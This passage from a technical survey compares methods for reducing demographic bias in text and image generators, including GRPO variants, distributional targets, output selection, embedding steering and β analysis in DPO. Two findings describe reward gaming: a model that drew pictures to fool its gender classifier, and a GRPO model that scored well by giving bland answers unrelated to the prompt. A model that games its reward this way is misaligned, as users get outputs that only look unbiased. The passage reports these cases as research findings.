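Chen and colleagues measured diversity across gender, age and race on a scale where 1 means equal shares. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, Fair-GRPO raised the score on neutral prompts from 0.73 to 0.82. On loaded prompts, such as requests for an "aggressive" or "professional" person, the 10th percentile of the scores rose from 0.37 to 0.56. The same classifiers supplied the training rewards and the test results, so the gains may partly reflect those classifiers' errors.

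MultiMaxPO, from Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation*, gives the set itself a score. For each category, such as a perceived race, it takes the picture in the set that represents the category best, and then adds up those best scores:

$$G_k(Y) = \sum_{d} \max_{y \in Y} r_d(y)$$

Here $k$ is the number of pictures in the set $Y$, and $r_d(y)$ measures how clearly picture $y$ belongs to category $d$. With two genders and a score of 1 for a match, a set with one man and one woman scores 2, while a set with two men or two women scores 1. No sum of scores for individual pictures could rank the mixed set above both of the others.

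Onoda and colleagues also prove when set size matters. If each picture belongs to exactly one category and category $d$ has probability $q_d$, the average score is

$$\mathbb{E}[G_k] = \sum_d \big[1 - (1-q_d)^k\big]$$

When $k$ is 1, each set is a single picture and the average score is 1 whatever the mix of categories, so training cannot improve it. For any larger $k$, the average score is highest when all categories are equally likely. With two pictures of doctors per set, a generator that draws 6% women scores 1.11 on average, and a balanced one scores 1.5.

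The comparison used the same reward model and training prompts and changed only how credit was assigned to pictures. The table gives fairness scores for five perceived races on 200 new occupation prompts. A score of 1 means equal shares. The race labels come from FairFace, a classifier not used in training.

| Method | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | FLUX.1-dev |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.494 | 0.387 |
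| Rewards for single pictures | 0.521 | 0.364 |
| Rewards based on category counts | 0.561 | 0.474 |
| MultiMaxPO | 0.771 | 0.581 |

Rewards for single pictures achieved almost nothing, as the proof predicts. This is the clearest evidence for comparing sets. It doesn't contradict the good results from single pairs in Wang and colleagues' test, because the labels in that test depended on whether each picture came from a balanced or a skewed set, while these single-picture rewards contained no information about the mix.

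The count-based method follows the design of Fair-GRPO. Onoda and colleagues suggest that it did less well because it assigns each picture to one category, so it gives no credit for a category with no pictures. MultiMaxPO can reward the picture that comes closest to a missing category.

Even MultiMaxPO didn't produce much balance within individual prompts. The fairness score combines pictures from all 200 prompts, so skews in opposite directions can cancel out. When pictures were grouped into batches of 16 from a single prompt, 19% of batches included all five races, up from 9% for the original Stable Diffusion model. A generator that produced each race equally often would include all five in 86% of batches.

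MultiMaxPO can't reward a group that never appears in the generator's pictures. None of SDXL's 100 pictures of engineers showed a woman, so MultiMaxPO would have had few or no pictures of women to reward. PopAlign doesn't have this problem, because the prompts for its winning sets explicitly specify women.

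## The case for methods that do without pairs

A developer who can score any text for bias, or who knows what mix of people an image generator should produce, doesn't need to build preference pairs. The developer can instead train the model on scores for its latest outputs, train it directly towards the chosen mix, or leave its weights alone and correct its inputs or outputs.

### Scoring groups of new answers

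Ordinary DPO is an "offline" method, since the pairs exist before training begins. Reddy, Yang and Zhai (2026), in *BiasGRPO*, argue that DPO generalises less well because the model generates no answers of its own during training. "Online" methods, such as PPO, train on answers that the current model has just written. But PPO relies on a critic, which Reddy and colleagues consider unreliable when the reward is as subjective as bias. In their PPO run, the critic's error fell only from 0.251 to 0.213.

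They use GRPO instead, which replaces the critic with a group average. For each prompt, the model writes several answers (four in the main experiment), and a reward model gives answer $i$ a score $r_i$. The advantage of that answer is

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(\mathbf r)}{\text{std}(\mathbf r)}$$

where $\mathbf r$ is the set of scores for the group. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. Suppose that four answers to a loaded prompt score 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5, where 1 means unbiased. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.15, so the advantages are −1, −0.33, −0.33 and 1.67. Even if all four answers are biased, the model learns which of them was least so.

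Dividing by the standard deviation can exaggerate small differences in reward. Four harmless answers that score 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.91 have advantages of −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 and 1.73. The difference of 0.01 may be only a quirk of the reward model, but it has as much influence as the large differences in the first example. If the reward model slightly favoured "she" over "he", GRPO could amplify that preference.

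BiasGRPO also scores each answer on its own. It compares that score with the group's average, but the score doesn't depend on the mix of answers, unlike the reward in Fair-GRPO. BiasGRPO is therefore an alternative to BiasDPO for bias that is visible in a single text, but not to PopAlign.

The reward model has only about 0.1 billion parameters. Reddy and colleagues collected 2,930 sentences from three bias benchmarks, arranged them in 9,000 sets of four, and had language models pick the most and the least biased sentence in each set. A ranking algorithm turned these choices into scores. A sentence about a chess player's strategy scored 0.96, and one that called Arab people violent scored 0. BiasGRPO still depends on comparisons, but it uses them to build a reward model that can score any new text.

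The training set has 20,999 prompts. About half are questions in the style of BiasDPO, most of them written by language models. Another 10,000 are the opening words of online comments, and 999 are short scenarios followed by a question that the scenario doesn't give enough information to answer. Every prompt also has a favourable and an unfavourable completion, which only DPO used.

Reddy and colleagues trained Phi-2, the model used in BiasDPO, for three epochs with each method. Their "DPO" is the IPO variant, which they chose because it had worked best for Allam.

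| Benchmark | Better score | Phi-2 | DPO | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOLD | lower | 0.0293 | 0.0222 | 0.0268 | 0.0140 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | lower | 0.0282 | 0.0234 | 0.0262 | 0.0198 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | higher | 0.2750 | 0.2823 | 0.2996 | 0.3123 |
| TruthfulQA | higher | 0.3843 | 0.3941 | 0.3929 | 0.3941 |

GRPO halved the toxicity score on BOLD, while DPO reduced it by about a quarter. GRPO's lead over DPO was statistically significant on every benchmark except TruthfulQA. But the gains on BBQ were small. The BBQ scores are consistent with a 2,600-question test on which Phi-2 answered 715 questions correctly, the DPO model 734, the PPO model 779 and the GRPO model 812. Random guessing among three options would get about 867 right.

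### What the BiasGRPO comparison isolates

The comparison between GRPO and PPO is fairly clean because both used the same prompts and reward model. The comparison with DPO is harder to interpret because DPO learned from written completions, whereas GRPO learned from the reward model instead. GRPO's lead could therefore come from the algorithm, the training signal or both. Some of the reward model's training sentences also came from BBQ, a benchmark Reddy and colleagues later used to test the methods, so GRPO and PPO had indirect access to BBQ material.

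A second GRPO run used a different reward model, which other researchers had built from human judgements of stereotypes. Its BOLD score was 0.0219, almost the same as DPO's 0.0222, so much of GRPO's advantage on toxicity came from the reward model. On BBQ, GRPO still scored 0.3096, well above DPO.

The appendix reports an online version of DPO, which is the most direct test of whether offline training limits DPO's results. The model wrote its own answers during training, and DPO used pairs of them. This version scored 0.0290 on BOLD and 0.2758 on BBQ, hardly different from the original model and worse than offline DPO on both. If a lack of new answers were DPO's main problem, the online version should have done better. DPO also doesn't have to be offline, since UDF-DPO generates and labels new rows in every round.

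Reddy and colleagues conclude that the size of the group matters more than training online. They varied it from two to eight:

| Answers per prompt | BOLD | RealToxicityPrompts | BBQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0243 | 0.0242 | 0.2781 |
| 4 | 0.0140 | 0.0198 | 0.3123 |
| 8 | 0.0124 | 0.0115 | 0.3781 |

It makes sense that GRPO does poorly with groups of two answers, because the better and worse answers then get equal and opposite advantages, however far apart their scores are. The model therefore learns no more from them than from a preference pair. A larger group preserves some information about how much the answers differ, but a group of eight also gives the model four times as many scored answers per prompt as a group of two. Without a run that holds the total number of answers constant, the test can't separate the benefit of normalising over a group from the benefit of more data.

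The DPO baseline may also have been weak. Its gap between favourable and unfavourable completions levelled off early in training, which Reddy and colleagues interpret as a limit of fixed pairs. But IPO sets a target for that gap, so the gap should level off when training succeeds. The target depends on β, which the paper doesn't report.

Allam's results point the same way. His IPO model raised Phi-2's BBQ score from 0.50 to 0.65, while Reddy and colleagues' version raised it by less than 0.01. Reddy and colleagues used only ambiguous questions about race, gender and religion, whereas Allam's overall score covers nine kinds of bias, but this can't fully explain the different results. On race, the untrained Phi-2 scored 0.19 in Reddy and colleagues' test and 0.77 in Allam's. BBQ has equal numbers of ambiguous and unambiguous questions, so a model that got 19% of the ambiguous ones right could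 score at most 0.60 on the full set, well below Allam's 0.77. The two projects probably also prompted the model or scored its answers differently, and their BBQ figures aren't comparable.

Some of the GRPO model's answers avoided bias by ignoring the prompt. To a comment that began by calling the president a jihadist, it replied with a sentence about a friend who had served in the US Army. When a prompt told it to fill a blank with "he" or "she", it wrote "the activist". Reddy and colleagues defend the second answer as inclusive, and argue that the steady TruthfulQA score rules out a general loss of comprehension. But they ran TruthfulQA as a multiple-choice test, which doesn't measure whether written answers stay on topic. The reward model scores only bias, so a bland, irrelevant sentence can earn a high reward.

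Reddy and colleagues found similar results on toxicity when they repeated the experiment on Llama 3.2 3B. GRPO lowered the BOLD score from 0.0169 to 0.0125, while DPO and PPO barely changed it. But every method made the model worse on BBQ, and GRPO lowered the score most, from 0.4869 to 0.4715. Reddy and colleagues suspect that the training set had too few questions like those in BBQ. So far, there is good evidence that GRPO reduces toxic text and much weaker evidence that it reduces stereotyping.

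Unlike offline DPO, GRPO needs a reward model that is accurate on whatever the model being trained might write, and enough computing power to generate text throughout training. Accuracy is hard to achieve. Reddy and colleagues' reward model was the best of the six scorers they compared, yet its scores had a rank correlation of only 0.47 with a widely used measure of attacks on identity. GRPO also offers no guarantee about how much bias remains.

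### Training a language model towards a target share

A developer who wants to reduce bias across many outputs often knows the desired result in advance, such as equal numbers of men and women. Three years before DPO appeared, Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman showed how to train a language model towards such a target in their paper *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (2020). They started with a GPT-2 model that wrote biographies. Only 7.4% of its biographies were about women, and they set a target of 50%.

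Many distributions meet that target, including one that repeats a single woman's biography half the time. Khalifa and colleagues look for the distribution $p$ that meets it with the smallest KL divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, a)$, from the original model $a$. They show that there is exactly one, and with a single target like this it has the form

$$p(x) \propto a(x)\,e^{\lambda \phi(x)}$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is 1 if biography $x$ is about a woman and 0 otherwise, and λ is the number that produces the right share. For the biographies, $e^\lambda$ must be 0.926/0.074, or about 12.5. Every biography of a woman becomes about 12.5 times as likely relative to every biography of a man, and relative likelihoods within each group stay the same.

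The formula is the same as the one for the best model in DPO's derivation, with $\lambda\phi(x)$ in place of the reward divided by β. When there is a KL penalty, methods that reward individual outputs can enforce a share, although Khalifa and colleagues argue that they can't. As with SDXL's doctors, the right reward for each biography of a woman, here about 2.5β, would have the same optimum. Khalifa's method adds a way to calculate the number. A program generates a large sample from the original model, gives each biography of a woman a weight of $e^\lambda$, and adjusts λ until the weighted share is 50%.

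The formula defines the target distribution but doesn't provide a way to generate text from it. Khalifa and colleagues therefore train a second model to approximate that distribution. They generate biographies with a recent version of this model and weight each one by its probability under the target divided by its probability under the version that generated it. They then train the model to make the heavily weighted biographies more likely.

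The trained model moved only part of the way towards the target, raising the share of women from 7.4% to about 36%. In another test, Khalifa and colleagues set targets for four fields at once. The share of biographies about scientists rose from 1.5% to about 20%, against a target of 40%, while the share about athletes fell from 19.5% to 11.9%, close to the target of 10%. When they aimed for only scientists, half of them women, 75% of the biographies were about scientists and 29% were about women. The theory guarantees that an ideal distribution exists, but not that training will reach it.

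The method preserved variety. In a test that required very positive text, Khalifa and colleagues compared it with reinforcement learning using a reward and a KL penalty, as in RLHF. The reinforcement learning model wrote the same sentence, thanking readers for supporting journalism, in 4,418 of 10,000 samples. Most experiments of this kind did not concern social bias, but a model that repeats itself will also show little variety in the people it depicts.

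A follow-up, *Sampling from Discrete Energy-Based Models with Quality/Efficiency Trade-offs* (2021), addresses how to generate text from the target distribution. As an example, it uses the same setting of scientists' biographies, half of them about women.

### Training an image generator towards a target share

*Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness* (Shen, Du and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to images. The method generates a batch of pictures for a prompt and uses a classifier to estimate, for instance, how likely each picture is to show a woman. It then selects the pictures that should change.

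Suppose the batch has ten pictures, two of women and eight of men, and the target is equal shares. The method draws ten labels by coin toss and assigns them to the pictures in the way that requires the least change, so the pictures that already look most female get the "female" labels. Over many draws, the five that look most female each get that label more often than not, so three pictures of men now have the target "female". The fifth and sixth pictures are borderline, since each gets its usual label in only 62% of draws, and the method can leave them out.

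The distributional alignment loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i\,:\,c_i \ge C} \log h(y_i \mid x_i)$$

where $N$ is the number of pictures, $y_i$ is the target label for picture $x_i$, $h(y_i \mid x_i)$ is the probability that the classifier assigns to that label, and $c_i$ is the share of draws in which the picture received it. Pictures with a share below the threshold $C$ don't count. The loss is large when the classifier disagrees with the targets.

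Training passes the gradient of this loss back from the classifier through the steps that generated the picture. This gives the model much more information than a preference label, because the gradient indicates which changes would make the picture look more female. The exact gradient is too unstable to use, because it multiplies the effects of successive denoising steps. Shen and colleagues therefore treat the input to each step as fixed, which removes this multiplication. Further losses keep each picture similar to the one the original model makes from the same noise, a role like that of DPO's reference model.

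Stable Diffusion 1.5 was tested on 50 occupations that were not in the training set, with a gender target, a race target or both. The bias score is the average difference between the groups' shares, so 0 means equal shares.

| Training target | Gender bias | Race bias |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Gender | 0.23 | 0.44 |
| Race | 0.74 | 0.12 |
| Gender and race | 0.16 | 0.09 |

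For gender, a score of 0.67 corresponds to a split of about 84 to 16, and 0.16 to about 58 to 42. Balancing one attribute did not reduce bias in the other, so a developer has to list every attribute that matters. Balancing gender and race also lowered the share of older people from 20% to 15%. When Shen and colleagues added a 25% target for older people, the model reached 24.8% on average, and gender and race remained balanced. They set the age target within each gender and race, because otherwise the model could have met all its targets with young white women and old black men.

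Only a small part of the model has to change. Training just five artificial tokens at the start of each prompt reduced gender bias to 0.24, about as much as training the text encoder did. Training the part of the model that draws the picture scored slightly better, but the model sometimes learned to exploit the classifier's errors by making pictures that the classifier labelled as one gender and people would see as the other.

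Unlike DPO, this method needs a classifier that can supply gradients, and it has to generate pictures throughout training. It doesn't transfer easily to language models, because gradients can't pass through the choice of a word. Its loss pushes the model towards the target shares, as measured by the classifier, but Shen and colleagues don't prove that training will reach them. The result for age was less accurate for individual occupations than on average.

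Fair-GRPO is a more recent way to train towards a target. It needs only the classifier's labels, not its gradients, and Chen and colleagues explain how to change its reward for targets other than equal shares. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, it raised their overall fairness score from 0.52 to 0.68 without making pictures match their prompts less well. Ordinary fine-tuning on their collection of labelled faces reached 0.62 and did weaken the match.

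### Choosing among a model's outputs

Companies offer many of the strongest models only as online services, so outside developers can't train them with DPO or any other method. Developers can still generate more outputs than they need and select from them. *Statistical attribute alignment for black-box generative AI via output post-processing* (Jiang, Austern and colleagues, 2026) shows how to do this so that the selected outputs have exactly the right distribution.

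Their basic algorithm first chooses how many pictures of each group to return. For ten pictures with equal chances of a man or a woman, it might toss ten coins and get six women and four men. It then calls the generator until it has at least six pictures of women and four of men, and returns six and four of them chosen at random. The results have exactly the distribution of ten fair coin tosses, whatever the generator's own mix, which the user doesn't need to know in advance. No training method described so far offers this guarantee.

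The price is extra calls. If $q_i$ is the target share of group $i$ and $p_i$ is its share in the generator's output, the expected number of calls for a single picture is

$$\sum_i \frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

If 6% of the doctors SDXL generates are women, drawing one picture from a balanced distribution takes an average of 0.5/0.94 + 0.5/0.06, or about 8.9, calls to the generator. For a large batch, the average falls to about 8.3 calls per picture. Jiang and colleagues prove that no exact selection method can do better than that. Exact selection is impossible if a group never appears in the generator's output.

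The same algorithm can remove statistical dependence, because a group can be a combination of attributes. In the income table from the first section, the two rare combinations each make up 10% of the rows and would need to make up 25% for gender and income to be independent. A program would have to generate about 2.5 rows for each one it kept to achieve this. UDF-DPO requires training and only partly removes the dependence. However, selection leaves everything else about each group unchanged, so it would not fix a generator that tends to show female doctors posing and male doctors working.

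Users who can accept a small error can stop early. One version of the algorithm stops when the remaining KL divergence from the target is provably below a chosen limit, and another when it reaches a maximum number of calls.

Selection needs considerably fewer generated pictures when the prompts are better. Jiang and colleagues asked HiDream, an image generator, for 1,000 headshots of medical workers without mentioning demographics. Only three of 16 combinations of gender, age and race appeared, all of them young women. Telling it to choose a combination at random produced five. Prompts that named a particular combination produced all 16, and 97% of the pictures matched the request. Selecting from those pictures brought the distribution very close to equal shares, with about three pictures generated for each one returned.

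Prompting for a specific group isn't always the best starting point. In one experiment, GPT-5.5 invented patients from US areas with different levels of social vulnerability, as measured by an official index based on factors such as poverty and housing. When the prompt asked for a particular level, the model got it right only 35% of the time, and exact selection took 21 calls per patient. When the prompt named a random county and didn't mention vulnerability, exact selection took 1.7 calls.

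Filling fixed quotas can distort later analysis. Jiang and colleagues used sets of 50 generated faces to measure how often a face recognition system mistakes two people for the same person. Such errors are far more common between people of the same gender, age and race. In a random sample from 16 equally likely groups, 6.25% of pairs belong to the same group, but in a set of 50 filled by quota, only about 4.4% do. The error rate for HiDream's pictures should have been 6.4%. Jiang and colleagues' method gave 6.1%, and quotas gave 4.7%.

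The guarantee applies only to the labels assigned to the pictures. Jiang and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to label gender, age and race, and its mistakes carry over to the selection. They show how to correct for this if the rate of each kind of mistake is known. Unlike DPO, selection needs extra calls for every request, but a user can change the target at any time without retraining.

### Correcting the prompt inside the model

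An image generator turns a prompt into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before drawing the image. *FairImagen* (Fu, Brown and colleagues, 2025) changes that embedding without changing the model's weights. It uses a small set of prompts that mention a gender or race, such as one about a lady at a computer, to find the directions in which the embeddings for different groups differ on average. It then projects each new prompt's embedding onto a space that keeps most of the prompt's meaning but little of those directions.

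Removing the information can make people in the pictures look androgynous. The method therefore adds random noise along the same directions, which pushes some pictures towards one group and some towards another.

Fu and colleagues tested this with Stable Diffusion 3 on 100 professions. A fairness score of 1 means that the groups appear in equal shares, and 0 means that only one group appears. For comparison, they wrote prompts that named each group equally often.

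| Method | Gender fairness | Match to prompt | Image quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.167 | 0.785 | 0.574 |
| FairImagen | 0.560 | 0.771 | 0.541 |
| Prompts naming each gender | 0.732 | 0.766 | 0.586 |

FairImagen's score corresponds to a gender split of about 72 to 28, compared with 92 to 8 for the original model. Naming the gender in the prompt worked better and didn't reduce image quality. Fu and colleagues object that people have to write such prompts by hand. They also found that naming the gender produced female medieval blacksmiths, popes and kings of France, whereas FairImagen mostly kept these figures male.

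The method has the advantage that it doesn't override strong associations, but its limit is that nobody chooses which associations survive. The projection can guarantee, at most, that the average embeddings for different groups no longer differ. The groups may still not appear equally often in the pictures, because a generator that receives no information about gender may still draw mostly men.

Kim, Kim and Baik (2026), in *Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization*, instead correct the embedding at intervals during denoising. Their method, text embedding steering, assigns each picture a target group according to a chosen distribution. At each correction, it estimates what the finished picture will look like and uses CLIP to compare the estimate with phrases such as "a male person" and "a female person". It then adjusts the embedding to bring the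 picture closer to its target, while a second loss term keeps the picture close to the original prompt.

On Stable Diffusion 2.1, this reduced a measure of imbalance from 0.85 to 0.26 for gender and from 0.63 to 0.15 for race. LightFair, the strongest of the other methods tested, reached 0.33 for gender and 0.40 for race. The correction had to be repeated to have much effect. In a separate test, a single early adjustment lowered gender imbalance only from 0.82 to 0.81, while repeated adjustments alone lowered it to 0.29. All these results come from six professions, so it is unclear how well the method works on other prompts.

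Text embedding steering needs no training data, but it does need access to the model's internals and extra computation for every picture. It also comes closer than FairImagen to setting the shares, because each picture has an assigned target. Whether the picture reaches that target depends on CLIP, which is itself biased, and the method doesn't discard pictures that miss. Jiang and colleagues' selection algorithm could then correct the remaining imbalance.

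## What β and the reference model determine in theory

Some alternatives to DPO let a developer set the final mix of outputs directly. With DPO, the developer instead sets β, and a lower β permits a larger departure from the reference model. Whether lowering β removes more bias depends on the rewards, and we can calculate the result from the formula for DPO's optimum.

That optimum multiplies each output's probability under the reference model by the exponential of its reward divided by β. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use the formula to compare two outputs. The normalising constant cancels, which leaves

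$$\log \frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{r(y_1) - r(y_2)}{\beta}$$

The first term on the right is the reference model's preference between the two outputs. β appears only in the second term, where it divides the difference in rewards.

### Equal rewards keep the original skew

As Li, Singh and Grover argued, labellers who don't care about a doctor's gender would leave SDXL's mix of 94 men to 6 women unchanged. In the formula, equal rewards make the second term zero, so the mix is the same whether β is 10 or 0.001. Lowering β weakens the penalty for moving away from the reference model, but equal rewards don't favour a move in either direction.

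GX-Chen and colleagues confirmed this in a small simulation. One answer started out 15 times as likely as another that earned the same reward, and it was still 15 times as likely after training.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, treat this as a flaw in the training objective. By their standard, a model should choose between two answers in the same proportions as people do, so if people split evenly, it should give each answer half the time. KL-penalised training fails to meet this standard whenever the reference model favours one answer. This happens even if the reward model describes people's preferences perfectly, so better preference data can't solve the problem.

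In the extreme case, which they call preference collapse, the minority answer practically disappears. This can happen in two ways. If the reference model gives an answer a probability near zero, multiplying by the exponential of an ordinary reward leaves it near zero. A small β can also magnify a modest majority, as it did in Ferrara and colleagues' experiment with first names. If the reference model gives two answers equal probability and β is 0.01, a 51% majority gives the favoured answer a 98% share.

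Uneven reference models are common in text. Xiao and colleagues drew pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B and calculated how often the reference model would choose each response over the other. Many of these rates were close to 0% or 100%, while the reward model's preferences were much more moderate. They suspect that length is partly responsible, because a text's probability is a product over its words and generally shrinks as the text gets longer. If one response's log probability is 20 lower than another's, its reward must be 20β higher for the two to become equally likely under the trained model. That lead is 2 when β is 0.1, which corresponds to winning 88% of comparisons, and 20 when β is 1, which no realistic set of human votes could show.

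### Equal shares need a different reward for each prompt

For half the doctors to be women, the reward for pictures of women must be β ln(94/6), or about 2.75β, higher than the reward for pictures of men. The next table shows this gap for several values of β, along with the share of comparisons in which pictures of women would have to be preferred under the Bradley-Terry model. The last column gives the share of women if the gap stays at 0.275, which produces an even split when β is 0.1.

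| β | Reward gap for equal shares | Matching win rate | Women if the gap is 0.275 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.138 | 53.4% | 94% |
| 0.1 | 0.275 | 56.8% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 1.38 | 79.8% | 10% |
| 1 | 2.75 | 94.0% | 8% |

With this gap fixed, halving β from 0.1 to 0.05 exactly reverses the original skew of 94% men, giving 94% women. Lowering β increases the effect of the reward, which makes the result fairer only up to a point.

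The value of β is meaningful only relative to the scale of the rewards. Xiao and colleagues note that the optimum depends only on the reward divided by β, so doubling both leaves it unchanged. They suggest that adjusting β can help to correct a reward model whose scores are too extreme or too moderate. However, this rescales every difference in reward by the same factor, and different prompts need different corrections.

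Suppose a developer gives every picture of a woman a bonus of 2.75β, whatever the occupation:

| Women in the reference model's pictures | Bonus needed for equal shares | Women after a bonus of 2.75β |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.60β | 14% |
| 6% | 2.75β | 50% |
| 40% | 0.41β | 91% |
| 90% | −2.20β | 99% |

The bonus that balances men and women among doctors leaves the most male-dominated occupation far from balanced. It also creates a new skew where the original imbalance was mild, and worsens the skew in the occupation that already showed mostly women. Changing β can't fix this, because β is the same for every prompt.

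Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, reaches the same conclusion from the other direction. He considers a reward of 1 for acceptable outputs and 0 for the rest, and works out which β produces a chosen share. If the reference model's acceptable share is $A$ and the target is $\mu$, then

$$\frac{1}{\beta} = \ln \frac{\mu}{1-\mu} + \ln \frac{1-A}{A}$$

A target of 90% needs a β of about 0.23 if the reference model starts at 10%, and about 0.45 if it starts at 50%. With a reward of 1 for pictures of women, equal shares would need a β of 0.36 for the doctors but 2.47 for an occupation with 40% women. Dymetman recommends that developers estimate the reference model's share from a sample, choose a target share, and calculate β from the two. That would work well for a single prompt, but adjusting the reward for each prompt is more practical for a model that has to handle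 thousands.

GX-Chen and colleagues propose Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), which adjusts rewards automatically. It picks a common output as an anchor from those whose reward exceeds a threshold. Every other output above the threshold then gets the anchor's reward plus β times the log of the ratio of the anchor's reference probability to its own. At the optimum, all the outputs above the threshold are equally likely.

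MARA equalises the probabilities of individual outputs, which doesn't necessarily balance groups. If the generator can make ten times as many distinct good pictures of male doctors as of female ones, giving each picture the same probability would make 91% of the doctors men. Balancing the groups would require a calculation that uses each group's total probability instead of the probability of a single picture.

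### Changing the penalty

The skew comes from the reference model, but changing the penalty could also change the optimum. The 2026 conference version of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* lists four factors that jointly determine the optimum: the reward, the reference model, the type of penalty and its strength.

DPO's derivation uses the reverse KL divergence, which averages over the trained model's outputs. With forward KL, which averages over the reference model's outputs, GX-Chen and colleagues show that the optimum is

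$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda - r(y)}$$

where Λ is a number larger than every reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. Outputs with equal rewards still keep the ratio they had in the reference model. Equal shares for the doctors would take a reward gap of 1.76β, compared with 2.75β under reverse KL. The difference matters more for very rare groups. As the original share of women approaches zero, the required gap approaches 2β under forward KL but grows without limit under reverse KL. Forward KL therefore makes it easier to restore a nearly absent group, but it still takes a deliberate reward to do so.

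Xiao and colleagues extend the point to the family of f-divergences, which includes both directions of KL. All of them multiply the reference probability by some function of the reward, so none removes the reference model's influence.

Preference matching RLHF drops the reference model from the penalty and instead rewards the model for the entropy, or spread, of its outputs. The optimal model then gives each answer a probability proportional to $e^{r(y)}$, so two answers with equal rewards are equally likely, whatever their probabilities under the reference model. But the reference model also keeps the text fluent. Without it, one trained model answered a prompt by repeating the word "thank" over and over.

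They therefore use a conditional version. The new rule applies to responses to which the reference model assigns a probability of at least α, and the old penalty applies to the rest. In their tests with a β of 1, this reduced the mismatch between the model's choices and the reward model's preferences by 29% for Llama-2-7B and 41% for OPT-1.3B. The tests covered general helpfulness and harmlessness, not demographic groups. The threshold could also limit bias reduction, because the outputs that a biased reference model most underrepresents are likely to fall below α, where the old penalty still keeps their probability low.

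### Very small values of β

As β approaches zero in Dymetman's setting, the optimal model stops producing unacceptable outputs and keeps the reference model's relative probabilities among the acceptable ones. Dymetman calls this distribution the filtered model. If pictures of women earn a reward of 1 and pictures of men earn 0, every doctor it generates will be a woman. If nine in ten of the reference model's women doctors look young, nine in ten of the filtered model's will too.

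In practice the result may be worse, because a real model may be unable to represent the filtered model. Dymetman illustrates this with sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is acceptable if its first and last tokens match, as they do in nine of the 27 possible sequences. The model's choice of each token depends only on the one before it, so it can't reliably make the last token match the first while varying the middle one.

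At a β of 0.2, the trained model put 97% of its probability on the sequences 000, 111 and 222. At a β of 0.1, it put 97% on 000 alone. The six acceptable sequences it had largely stopped producing make up about 49% of the filtered model's probability. A model of the same kind could have come much closer to the filtered model, but only by producing more unacceptable sequences. When β is small, a slight gain in the share of acceptable sequences outweighs a large loss of variety.

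Dymetman calls this a qualitative prediction rather than a guarantee, and a three-token model is much simpler than a chatbot. In a further test, a model that could represent the filtered model exactly also collapsed at small β, so the model's limitations aren't the only cause. The steep early gains in acceptability pulled training towards a few sequences. For bias reduction, this means that even if a reward treats several groups as equally good, some may disappear from the model's outputs after training at a small β.

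### Negative PMI as the reward

The rewards discussed so far came from labellers or from a rule about gender. Li and colleagues instead use negative pointwise mutual information (PMI), which is high for combinations the generator produces too rarely. Because this reward reflects the skew, it can correct the skew without anyone working out a separate bonus for each case.

A general result explains why. Suppose a developer knows the distribution $t(y)$ that the model should have, and sets the reward to

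$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{t(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Dividing the reward by β and taking the exponential gives $t/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and multiplying that by $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives $t$, so the optimum is exactly the target. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) uses a reward of this type, which it calls a log-density correction, to recover a chosen mixture of two bell curves.

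For the table of gender $s$ and income $d$, the target is independence, $p(s)\,p(d)$. The correct reward is then −β times PMI, so negative PMI alone is correct only when β is 1.

For other values, suppose a program scores every combination once, using the reference model's probabilities $p$, and training reaches the optimum for those scores. Substituting negative PMI into the formula gives

$$\pi^*(s,d) \;\propto\; p(s,d)^{\,1-1/\beta}\,\big[p(s)\,p(d)\big]^{1/\beta}$$

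In the reference table, the common combinations (high-income men and low-income women) have a probability of 0.4 each and the rare ones 0.1 each, a ratio of 4. The new ratio is $4^{\,1-1/\beta}$. At a β of 10, it is 3.48, and the probabilities become about 0.388 and 0.112, so the bias hardly changes. At a β of 1, every combination has a probability of 0.25, and income is independent of gender. At a β of 0.5, the ratio is one quarter, so the common and rare combinations swap probabilities and women out-earn men by the original margin.

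At a β of 0.5, the mutual information would be 0.193 nats, the same as in the original table, even though the association had reversed. Anyone who looked only at mutual information could conclude that training had no effect.

### Rescoring the rows

Li and colleagues generate new rows and recalculate the scores after each round, because PMI depends on the current model. In the income table, the reward gap between a rare and a common combination equals the log of the current ratio between the two cells, so the gap shrinks as the bias decreases.

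Suppose the reference model stays fixed, with its ratio of 4. Let $R$ be the ratio at which the model is already optimal for its own scores, so that rescoring would change nothing. The formula then requires

$$\ln R = \ln 4 - \frac{\ln R}{\beta}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \ln R = \frac{\beta}{1+\beta}\,\ln 4$$

The result also optimises the mutual information objective with a reverse KL penalty. The next table compares this result with scoring the rows only once.

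| β | Ratio, scored once | Men with high incomes | Ratio, rescored until consistent | Men with high incomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.48 | 77.7% | 3.53 | 77.9% |
| 2 | 2.00 | 66.7% | 2.52 | 71.6% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 50.0% | 2.00 | 66.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 20.0% | 1.59 | 61.4% |
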